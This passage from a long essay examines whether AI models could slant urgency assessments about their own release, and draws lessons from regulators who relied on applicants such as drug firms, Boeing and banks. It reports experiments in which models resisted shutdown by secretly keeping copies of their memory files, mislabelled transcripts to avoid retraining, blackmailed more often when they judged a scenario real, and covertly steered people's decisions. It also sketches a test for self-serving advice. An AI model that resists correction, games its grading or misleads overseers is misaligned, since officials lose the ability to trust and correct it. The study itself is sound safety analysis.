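
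The follow-up also includes a case of self-protection. Gemini had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully, but when ordered to shut down, it copied its memory files to a public site. When told to remove them, it secretly kept a copy. Lynch and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the case shows only that the behaviour can occur.

### A grader that changes its verdict

Another of their experiments is much closer to a slanted briefing. The researchers collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction because it objected to distressing AI models or to helping with mass surveillance. They asked other models to label whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions in each transcript. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

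The researchers then varied one sentence about what would happen next. In the standard version, the developer would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train this behaviour out of future models. With that wording, Mythos Preview, the model that had reviewed Anthropic's alignment evidence on Opus 4.7, gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 attempts. Removing the sentence lowered the figure to 27.8 per cent, and reversing it, so that "compliant" transcripts would be the bad examples, lowered it to 16.7 per cent. For Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence reduced the error rate from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose the other label because of what the truthful label would lead to.

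Models from other developers gave the wrong label in 1 to 14 per cent of attempts in the standard version. The researchers had chosen transcripts about things that Claude models tend to care about and hadn't looked equally hard for issues that might sway the others, so this result doesn't show that the other models are safer judges in general.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" greatly reduced errors. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7 per cent, although it often refused to give a label. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, most Claude judges usually declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7 per cent of attempts.

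A model can change its answer to a factual question because of what people will do with the answer, and it can do so for reasons many people would respect, such as opposing mass surveillance. A model that expected its release to save lives might exaggerate a threat for similar reasons. Estimating a rival's progress leaves more room for this than choosing between two labels, because no definition can settle the right number.

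### Why staged tests can mislead in either direction

The researchers rewrote scenarios until some model misbehaved, then tested other models on them, so the rates may be much higher than in ordinary work. This process also favoured scenarios that worked on particular models, so a model's low rate may only mean that nobody found the version that would have made it misbehave.

Staged tests can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2025 study, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic later reported large improvements on the original blackmail tests. But when researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7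 per cent.

The effect is sometimes less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be a test. It acted secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much.

### Steering a person to a wrong decision

To mislead a reader, a model must be able to slant its advice without the reader noticing. Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024). People made a business decision for a fictional company, using a large set of documents and a model's help. The researchers had secretly told the model to steer them towards the wrong option. Models that pushed harder misled more people but also aroused more suspicion.

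Later work suggests that suspicion is a weaker defence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions on which tactics to use. In the financial tasks, roughly 60 per cent of people moved towards the harmful option after talking to a manipulative agent, compared with about 36 per cent after talking to a neutral one.

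In both studies the researchers supplied the hidden goal, so the results are evidence only of how models can influence a reader. The blackmail and labelling experiments are evidence of what models might choose to do. No experiment has yet tested both whether a model would choose to slant advice about its own release and whether that advice would influence the decision.

### How Anthropic rates the risk to government decisions

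Anthropic has considered the danger that a model might slant what governments read. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) listed "decision sabotage within major governments", and the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that METR reviewed covered the danger again. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic said it believed that governments accounted for a large majority of the risk from use outside AI developers.

The report rates the model's apparent lack of any consistent wish to slant its advice as a strong protection, and governments' cautious adoption of new technology as a moderate one. It rates monitoring as weak because Anthropic sees much less of what happens in a government office than in its own. The strong rating rests mainly on Anthropic's general alignment tests, plus what it calls "very lightweight" checks of whether the model would behave differently in government work.

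Anthropic also expected that influencing key decisions would take many interactions with officials and their advisers, and much strategy about what to show each of them. That is plausible for the general direction of policy, but influencing a release decision could take much less. One threat analysis might be enough if it arrived in the week of the vote. Copies of a model that share a slant would also push different officials the same way without any plan.

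The report lists conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. One is credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relies on any language model in a way that lets the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's reassurance therefore depends partly on how officials use language models, which the company can't easily observe. Anthropic's wider risk report from February has a separate section on Claude Gov, a variant based on Sonnet 4.5.

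Anthropic did not rate this risk for Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers six pathways, all inside the company, and leaves out those that depend on outside use because the model had no general release. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Leaving out governments made sense for estimating harm across all offices that might use the model, but the people who decide on a wider release may be among the few who already have access, particularly when they are the developer's own executives.

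The pathway returned as the last of eight in Anthropic's August report, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic argued that outside use was probably lower in volume and more conservative, and it now rated the overall risk "low". Much of its case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting without leaving evidence that its monitoring would catch. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble. During one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked three real websites. The company found out only in a later review, and a slanted paragraph in a briefing would be far harder to spot than that activity.

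The August report also covered "Model 2", an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that the company has no current plans to release it. If such a model helped write the case for releasing a weaker one, its name might never appear in the public documents.

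### A test of self-serving urgency

There appears to be no published test in which a model judges the urgency of its own release, but the labelling experiment suggests how to build one. Researchers could write several hundred briefing packs about rival developers and ask the model how likely each rival is to catch up within two months. They would keep the evidence in each pack fixed and change only what they told the model about the decision, since the right answer depends only on the evidence.

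| What the model learns about the use of its answer | What a shift would suggest, compared with no stated use |
|---|---|
| A high answer will speed up its own release | A rise suggests that it favours itself |
| A high answer will speed up a sibling's release | A rise suggests that it favours its developer's models |
| A high answer will speed up an unrelated model's release | A rise suggests that it favours AI releases in general |
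| A high answer will lead to longer tests of the model itself | A fall suggests that it favours itself |

A model might give higher answers whenever someone mentions a release, because the subject sounds serious. The version where a higher answer means longer tests helps check for this. If the model's answers rise when higher answers would help its release and fall when they would delay it, that habit is a poor explanation.

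The test would need many packs. Suppose the model calls the threat imminent in 55 per cent of packs when its own release is at stake and in 40 per cent when no use is stated. With 200 packs in each version, and treating the answers as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the slant runs from about 5 to 25 percentage points. With 20 packs in each, it runs from about −16 to 46, which is too wide to show whether the model slants its advice at all. Researchers would need about 300 packs in each version to distinguish an observed slant of 8 points from chance.

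They would also have to find out whether the slant changes anyone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind project, offers a design for this. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, it measured how often a model used manipulative cues and, separately, how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed compared with those who had only read information cards. The project gave its models a covert goal, which a test of self-serving urgency would have to leave out, because the purpose is to learn whether the model has such a goal without being given one.

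A model that recognised the test could give the same answers in every version. Researchers could make the test harder to recognise by hiding the packs among months of ordinary analytical work, though a very capable model might still notice the repeated evidence.

### How far people follow machine advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. An official who has used an assistant for a few months and read some articles might well be in the middle group. But the participants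 were members of the public doing a short task with a right answer, so the findings may not apply to officials who spend a week debating a foreign laboratory.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, however, found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been warier than usual because they took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to accuse families wrongly of benefit fraud.

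Professionals can give a model's advice too little weight. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. US national security experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Doctors show the same pattern with language models. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for difficult diagnoses. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

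If officials discount a model's advice this heavily, a slanted urgency report is less dangerous, but a correct one is also less useful. An official who ignores a model's correct warning of an attack could do serious harm by waiting. The aircraft, benefit and forecasting experiments also tested short outputs, such as a label or a number, whereas a language model also gives reasons, which people respond to.

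*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) had people answer questions, read a model's analysis and answer again. The analyses raised average accuracy from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, though all but one of the models also did non-trivial harm. Some participants wrote that they had deferred to the analysis as an expert source. Others had changed their answers because the model made a bad outcome vivid, which made overlooking it seem worse. A threat analysis by its nature makes bad outcomes vivid, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

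People are also poor at noticing when the reasons are bad. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports a user study of more than 200 participants. Most based their decisions on the AI's explanations, and deliberately misleading explanations did not substantially reduce their trust.

### Persuasion by volume of facts

The largest persuasion experiments suggest why a long briefing can be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the message to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims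 less accurate.

Officials are used to briefings full of facts and tend to treat detail as a sign of care. But the experiments measured opinions on issues such as taxation and immigration, and the participants had no staff to check claims and nothing to lose by changing their minds. An official should be harder to persuade if their department checks the claims.

A model may also agree with whatever the official already thinks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes the evidence on how much this affects decisions as very limited. It sets up an experiment in which 1,500 participants, across 30 kinds of decision, state which way they are leaning before they consult the AI. Officials often do the same when they ask for help with a memo, since the request usually reveals which conclusion the memo should support.

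### What a deadline does to checking

Wrong advice from a machine leads even trained people to make more mistakes. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of automation bias, mostly from medicine, and estimated that wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26 per cent more likely. They listed workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that encourage the bias.

A rough calculation shows how much a short deadline can reduce the chance of catching a false claim. Suppose a briefing rests on 40 factual claims, three of them false, and an official's staff need 20 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take a little over 13 hours. In an eight-hour day, staff could check 24 claims picked at random and would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. If the decision were due in two hours, they could check only six, and the chance would fall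 to 39 per cent.

An urgency judgement is unusual because accepting it shortens the time for testing it. If a briefing on road safety is wrong, officials can still find out next month. But if they are told that the country can't wait another week for a model's release, they are less likely to spend that week on work that might refute the claim. This can happen even if they don't believe the claim, as long as they take it seriously enough to hold the meeting earlier.

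### What officials already use models for

Officials in several countries consult commercial models for policy work, but none of the known cases matches the full scenario.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. *New Scientist* obtained the record in 2025 through a freedom of information request. Kyle's department is responsible for the AI Security Institute, so a minister with a say in AI policy was asking an AI product about AI adoption. However, no release depended on the answer, and he might have asked any consultant the same question.

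Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told a newspaper in 2025 that he often used AI services for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether his government should think the opposite. This is closer to the scenario in one respect, because a head of government was asking a model for objections, which it could raise or omit, but he was not asking about the model's own future.

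ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. Speed was a large part of the appeal, and the department's top lawyer told staff that the rules only needed to be good enough. These officials turned to the model because they were already in a hurry, whereas in the scenario the model's advice causes the hurry. Gemini also has no obvious stake in the rules, since they concern transport.

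The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an assistant called Elsa in June 2025, built on Anthropic's Claude, to help staff summarise reports of side effects and review trial plans. Employees told CNN the following month that it sometimes invented studies. Elsa is used in a real approval process, but that process is for medicines, so a false citation about a drug does not help Claude get released.

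Intelligence work is the use of AI models most like writing a threat analysis. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that government employees and contractors have used Claude to query surveillance databases and automate parts of their intelligence work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that one person could now automate work that once took teams of analysts. The cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Mythos class, and they concern surveillance of people rather than judging a rival's progress. Even so, an analyst who works alone with a model has no colleague to disagree with it.

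## What regulators learned from relying on applicants

Regulators relied on evidence from interested parties long before AI models could write it. Drug companies test their own drugs, aircraft makers check much of their own design work, and large banks estimate their own losses. In each case the applicant, the company seeking approval, supplies most of what the regulator knows.

Regulators rely on applicants for practical reasons. Testing is expensive, and the company that will profit from a product can reasonably pay for it. The engineers who designed a flight-control system understand it better than a visiting inspector, and only a bank has the full records of its borrowers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had about 1,340 certification staff around 2020 and relied on about 7,500 outsiders authorised to act for it. If its own staff had done all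 the work, new aircraft, including those with better safety equipment, would have waited much longer for approval. An office with 10 million dollars a year to test AI models has the same reasons to accept help.

### Drug trials run by the manufacturer

Since 1962, American law has required a company to show in well-controlled trials that a new drug works. The company designs the trials, recruits the doctors and collects the results. It then gives the Food and Drug Administration the data on individual patients as well as its own summary. The agency's statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others, and inspectors visit some of the trial sites to compare the submitted data with patients' records.

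Company-funded trials still tend to favour the company's products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 60 per cent of the other studies found that the product worked, about 76 per cent of sponsored studies would.

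The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks of method, and they were more likely to be properly blinded, meaning that people in the trial didn't know who was receiving the drug. A reviewer who scored only the methods would therefore have missed the difference in results. A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or choosing a convenient outcome to measure. It may also run trials only on drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. Lundh and colleagues attribute the pattern to industry bias, but this kind of comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

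They also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, so an official who reads only the conclusions is more likely to be misled than one who reads the results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the same pattern in animal research on statins, a class of heart drugs. Industry-sponsored studies showed smaller benefits than independent ones, yet 18 of 19 drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent studies.

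Openness about methods doesn't seem to remove the tendency of industry-funded trials to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Trials with a published analysis plan favoured the sponsor about as often as trials without one. Only five of the 409 had made their data available, while the rest either offered no access or provided it in some other way.

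The FDA sees complete data, which gives it a large advantage over someone who reads only published papers. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51 per cent) positive. Most of the negative or doubtful trials had never been published, and some had been published with a positive slant, so 94 per cent of the published trials looked positive.

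Regulators can correct a slanted summary of a trial by re-analyzing its data, but they can't analyze a trial that the sponsor chose not to run. A threat analysis can be selective in the same way, even if every figure in it is correct.

### The laboratory that faked its tests

Makers of pesticides and other chemicals often paid outside laboratories to test their products on animals. In the 1970s the largest private laboratory in the United States was Industrial Bio-Test, or IBT. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 per cent of those done in private American laboratories. Regulators mostly read its reports and trusted that IBT had done the work they described.

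An FDA scientist, Adrian Gross, visited IBT and examined its raw data. According to the laboratory supplier OnePointe Solutions, he kept finding the abbreviation TBD, which meant "too badly decomposed", because animals had rotted before anyone examined them. OnePointe reports that the FDA audited 867 IBT studies and found 618, or 71 per cent, invalid. The campaign site ExposedbyCMD reports that the Environmental Protection Agency privately estimated that about 80 per cent of the IBT data it had received for registering chemicals was missing, fraudulent or invalid. Neither source is first-hand, and ExposedbyCMD campaigns against the industry, but both accounts indicate that most of IBT's work was unusable.

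By then the EPA had already registered some pesticides on the basis of this data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting. In 1983 a Chicago court convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud. Because so many manufacturers had used the same laboratory, its failure cast doubt on otherwise unrelated products. Government departments that all consult the same AI model run a similar risk.

The regulators responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice. The FDA's version took effect in June 1979, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, and the EPA set its own standards in 1983. A laboratory must write a plan before each study, make one scientist responsible for the study, and keep the raw data and specimens. The work is inspected by a quality unit separate from the study's staff. The EPA also inspects laboratories and audits their data.

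These rules make it harder to invent results, because a fraudster has to forge the underlying records as well as the final report. They don't ensure that a study addresses the right question or uses a sensitive enough test. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry testing, objects that Good Laboratory Practice doesn't guarantee scientific quality and that the manufacturer still pays the laboratory. It also points to fraud at Craven Labs in the 1990s, after the rules had taken effect. Inspections have been a weak point too. *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by the GAO, which audits for Congress, called for improvements to the EPA's inspection programme.

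### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA not only accepts applicants' data but also authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check, on the agency's behalf, that a design meets its rules. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

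The new aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and placed differently, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly and two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

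Boeing had mentioned MCAS to the FAA, but in a way that was easy to overlook. At a meeting in May 2012 it showed 482 slides, with only two lines about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how more important facts did not reach the agency. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

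In 2013 one of these representatives agreed to a plan not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that emphasising it would add costs, certification work and pilot training. In 2016 another representative raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two faults central to both crashes. Those concerns did not reach the FAA either. Boeing surveyed its representatives that year, and 39 per cent of those who replied felt undue pressure.

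Boeing was under that pressure partly because it was trying to catch up with the Airbus A320neo. The committee's staff found that this had led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. The urgency inside the company was enough to distort the evidence Boeing gave the FAA, without anyone having to convince the agency that the country faced an emergency.

The committee concluded that some of the omissions didn't break any rules. The Department of Transportation's internal auditor, the OIG, also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A regulator can therefore follow its procedure and still not fully understand what it is approving.

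To decide whether the aircraft could fly again after the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing inappropriately influenced these tests, which were meant to be an independent check on the company's own earlier work.

### Reform and the return of delegation

Congress passed major changes to aircraft certification in December 2020 (Aviación al Día, 2025). The law allows the FAA to impose larger fines on manufacturers that pressure the employees who represent the agency. It also required an expert review of this arrangement, and the page for the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) lists 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA agreed with all of them.

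Meanwhile, the FAA had taken back the narrower task of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each new aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. It began issuing them itself for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing still had manufacturing problems. In January 2024 a 737 MAX 9 had a mid-air emergency because four bolts were missing, and the head of the FAA acknowledged that the agency's earlier oversight had been too lenient.

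In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue certificates again, at first only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, quality findings were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. The FAA then allowed Boeing to issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

Alternating weeks is a good way to test an inspector who has a stake in the result. If Boeing's staff had missed faults that the FAA's staff would have caught, Boeing's weeks should have had fewer recorded faults. The comparison is limited because everyone knew whose week it was and Boeing's inspectors had an obvious reason to be careful during the trial. It also covered only whether an aircraft matched its approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so a perfect inspector of finished aircraft would have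 passed it. In June 2026 the department's auditor still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Bank regulators require banks to hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Under the first international agreement on this, Basel I, regulators put loans into broad categories and gave each category a fixed weight. Basel II, from 2004, let large banks use their own models instead. A bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default (PD), the share of the loan it would then lose (LGD) and the amount outstanding at that point (EAD). The expected loss on a loan is

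PD × LGD × EAD.

A loan of 10 million euros with a 2 per cent chance of default and a 40 per cent loss on default has an expected loss of 80,000 euros. A bank that reports a 1 per cent chance of default halves that figure and can usually hold less capital, which benefits its shareholders unless the losses occur.

Germany introduced the new approach in stages, which let researchers compare loans under the two systems. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that banks' estimates under the new system were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on average. Loans made under it defaulted more often and lost more money, yet had lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about risks that they understated in their reports to the regulator.

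A supervisor can't detect a small error in a bank's predicted default rate from a handful of loans. Suppose a bank predicts that 1.5 per cent of its loans will default within a year, and the true rate is 2 per cent. The supervisor would need about 2,300 loans before a difference of half a percentage point fell outside the normal range of chance, and more in practice because defaults tend to cluster in recessions.

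Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, measured bias in banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults. Several banks often share a large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the same borrower's risk, so differences between the estimates must come from the banks. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates, reported lower risks. Across whole portfolios, the difference in estimated default probability was as large as one percentage point.

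Plosser and Santos found in the published version that the bias was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they were less informative as well as too low. A regulator could correct a constant error by adding the same amount to every estimate, but that wouldn't restore the missing information.

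In the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), Begley and colleagues describe their finding that banks under-reported their trading risk more when the financial system was under stress. Their reports were therefore least informative when regulators most needed accurate ones. If AI developers behave similarly, their risk estimates may be least reliable in a close race.

Regulators responded partly by limiting how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. Under the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 as part of Basel III, a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives 100 billion euros and the bank's models give 60 billion, the bank must use 72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, it needs 5.8 billion euros of capital instead of 4.8 billion.

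The floor works even if nobody can prove that the bank's models are wrong. The bank can still gain by lowering its estimate from 100 billion to 72.5 billion, but it gains nothing by going lower. The floor also makes an honest bank with unusually safe loans hold more capital than it needs. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025. Behn and colleagues had doubted that Basel III's added complexity would make banks more stable, and preferred simpler and more transparent rules.

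### Drug companies that ask for speed

In these cases the applicant mainly supplied evidence about safety or quality. Drug companies can also ask the FDA to move faster. Under a 2012 law, a company can request "breakthrough" status for a drug against a serious disease if early evidence suggests that it is much better than existing treatments. If the FDA agrees, it advises the company more closely during development. A company can also request priority review, which the agency aims to finish in six months instead of ten.

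A drug company that asks the FDA for faster review has an interest in the decision, since earlier approval means earlier sales. But FDA doctors can learn from other sources how many people a disease kills and how well existing treatments work. They depend on the company mainly for the claim that the new drug would help. The agency has granted only about four in ten requests for breakthrough status, so it doesn't accept every company's claim of urgency. Faster review also leaves the legal standard for approval unchanged, whereas an official who skips a release gate for an AI model removes the check.

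A deadline may reduce the quality of a review. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the two months before an FDA deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data.

### Aducanumab

In the case of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, a regulator worked too closely with an applicant when the need for a treatment was real. About six million Americans had the disease, and no approved drug slowed it. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Later that year it announced that more complete data contradicted this prediction for one trial. Patients on the high dose in that trial declined 22 per cent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

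FDA staff and Biogen worked together on how to interpret these results. Staff of two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen within a year. The agency and the company also prepared a joint briefing document for the outside experts who advised on approval. The same package included a review by an FDA statistician who disagreed with the favourable reading. None of the 11 experts voted to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked.

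The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 anyway. It used a different path, which allows approval when a drug changes a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In this case the measure was the amount of amyloid, a protein that the drug removed from the brain. Three of the outside experts resigned, Medicare restricted payment for the drug, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling it.

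Later trials make the FDA's decision look somewhat less strange. Two other drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed decline modestly, so the biological argument was at least plausible. But the FDA didn't have these results when it decided, and they don't show that aducanumab itself worked.

Regulators could confirm from patients, doctors and public statistics that people urgently needed a treatment, so their judgement of urgency didn't depend on Biogen. But this well-founded sense of urgency made weak evidence of benefit more acceptable to them. A real foreign threat could similarly make weak evidence of an AI model's safety more acceptable.

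### The missile gap

The US Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles are a closer parallel to an AI model's warning about a foreign rival. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. A large Soviet force would justify more American bombers and missiles, so the Air Force had an interest in the answer, and it also employed many of the analysts who estimated the size of that force.

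In June 1961 the main American intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at between 50 and 100. Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 120. The Army and Navy, whose budgets depended less on a Soviet missile lead, thought there were only a few. In September, after analysts had studied more satellite photographs, the main estimate fell to between 10 and 25. Historians now put the real number at about four.

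The Air Force's estimate was about 30 times too high, but the main estimate in June was also 12 to 25 times too high, so the Air Force's interest explains only part of the error. Analysts knew what Soviet factories could produce but had too little evidence of what they had produced. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made this worse by boasting about his missiles. Consulting a second agency would have helped only if it had better evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently.

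Satellites eventually provided better evidence, but the main estimate did not fall that far until a year after the United States recovered its first spy satellite film in August 1960. By then, President Kennedy had already asked Congress, in March 1961, for money to speed up the American missile programme. He had other reasons to do so, such as making American forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but a programme started because of an estimate is harder to change than the estimate itself.

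Kennedy's officials could read the dissents, unlike an official with a single AI adviser. They knew which service had made each estimate and what that service stood to gain. If one model had drafted the assessments for the Air Force, the Army and the Navy, the officials might never have seen the disagreement.

### How a model differs from an applicant

The comparison with applicants is useful, but a model under review differs from a company in ways that affect which of these fixes would work.

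| Point of comparison | Applicant | Model under review |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Known: approval and profit | Unknown: perhaps release, perhaps nothing consistent |
| Records to audit | Patient files, laboratory data, loan repayments | The sources it cites; often nothing for a forecast |
| Skill of the reviewer | Usually enough to follow the argument, given time and access | May fall behind as models improve |
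| Punishment | Fines, prison, loss of a licence | May mean nothing to the model |
| Repeated questions | Staff remember earlier answers and consult lawyers | Fresh copies can answer thousands of times |

An applicant's bias is easier to correct for when its interest is known. If a supervisor knows that banks understate the chance of default by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on average, adding 0.75 points leaves an average error of no more than 0.25. If a model's estimates could average anywhere from 10 points too low to 30 points too high, the best adjustment still leaves an average error of up to 20 points. The official may not know the direction of the bias, since a model might exaggerate a threat to speed up its release or play it down to avoid closer scrutiny.

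People within a company also have different motives. Despite Boeing's clear interest, one of its own representatives objected to the design of MCAS, and whistleblowers later gave documents to Congress. A model has no colleagues who might leak its undisclosed doubts. Developers can partly make up for this by reading the model's written reasoning before a release, whereas investigators obtained many of Boeing's internal messages only after people had died. But the reasoning may leave out what determined the model's answer.

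Audits exposed Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories because a real toxicology study leaves physical evidence, such as tissue samples and daily notes. A forecast of when a rival will deploy a dangerous model has no comparable record to check, so an official can confirm it only by waiting, which the model under review advises against.

The difference in skill is probably smaller than it first appears. The FAA failed to understand MCAS even though human engineers had designed it and could have explained it in an afternoon. The agency's staff lacked a clear account of the software, and greater intelligence would not have supplied it. Regulators would therefore benefit from demanding simpler explanations, whether the applicant's experts are people or models. The difference becomes more serious if a model can construct an argument whose flaw no human reviewer would find even with every document available.

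Punishment has a mixed record even with companies. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) concludes that actual penalties gave banks only weak incentives to improve their models and failed to deter misreporting. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay, or owed under an earlier settlement, about $6.6 million in FAA penalties, partly for putting pressure on its representatives. That was roughly one hour of its 2020 revenue. A month earlier, it had agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. A large penalty may deter a company, but it usually comes years after the harm.

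It is unclear what would punish a model. The threat of being retrained or replaced could deter a model that wants to avoid it, but would also give that model a reason to hide its faults. In the blackmail experiments, the threat of replacement was one of the conditions that led models to misbehave. A government can instead fine the developer, which wouldn't deter the model but would give the developer a reason to look for slanted advice before it reaches officials.

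The model's main advantage as a witness is that it can be questioned repeatedly. Plosser and Santos had to use shared loans to find many banks judging the same borrower. If a supervisor asked a bank's risk staff the same question twice, they would remember the first time. Fresh copies of a model have no such memory, which makes it possible to test whether its judgments of urgency are self-serving. The main limitation is that a model may recognise the test, as Boeing's inspectors knew which weeks were theirs. The results may also stop applying when the developer updates the model.

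In practice, the official also deals with an applicant, the developer, which wants the model released. When the model's output supports the developer's claim that delay is dangerous, the official may mistake this for independent confirmation, even though the developer trained the model and its executives may have used it to form their own view of the rival.

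## Safeguards and what each would catch

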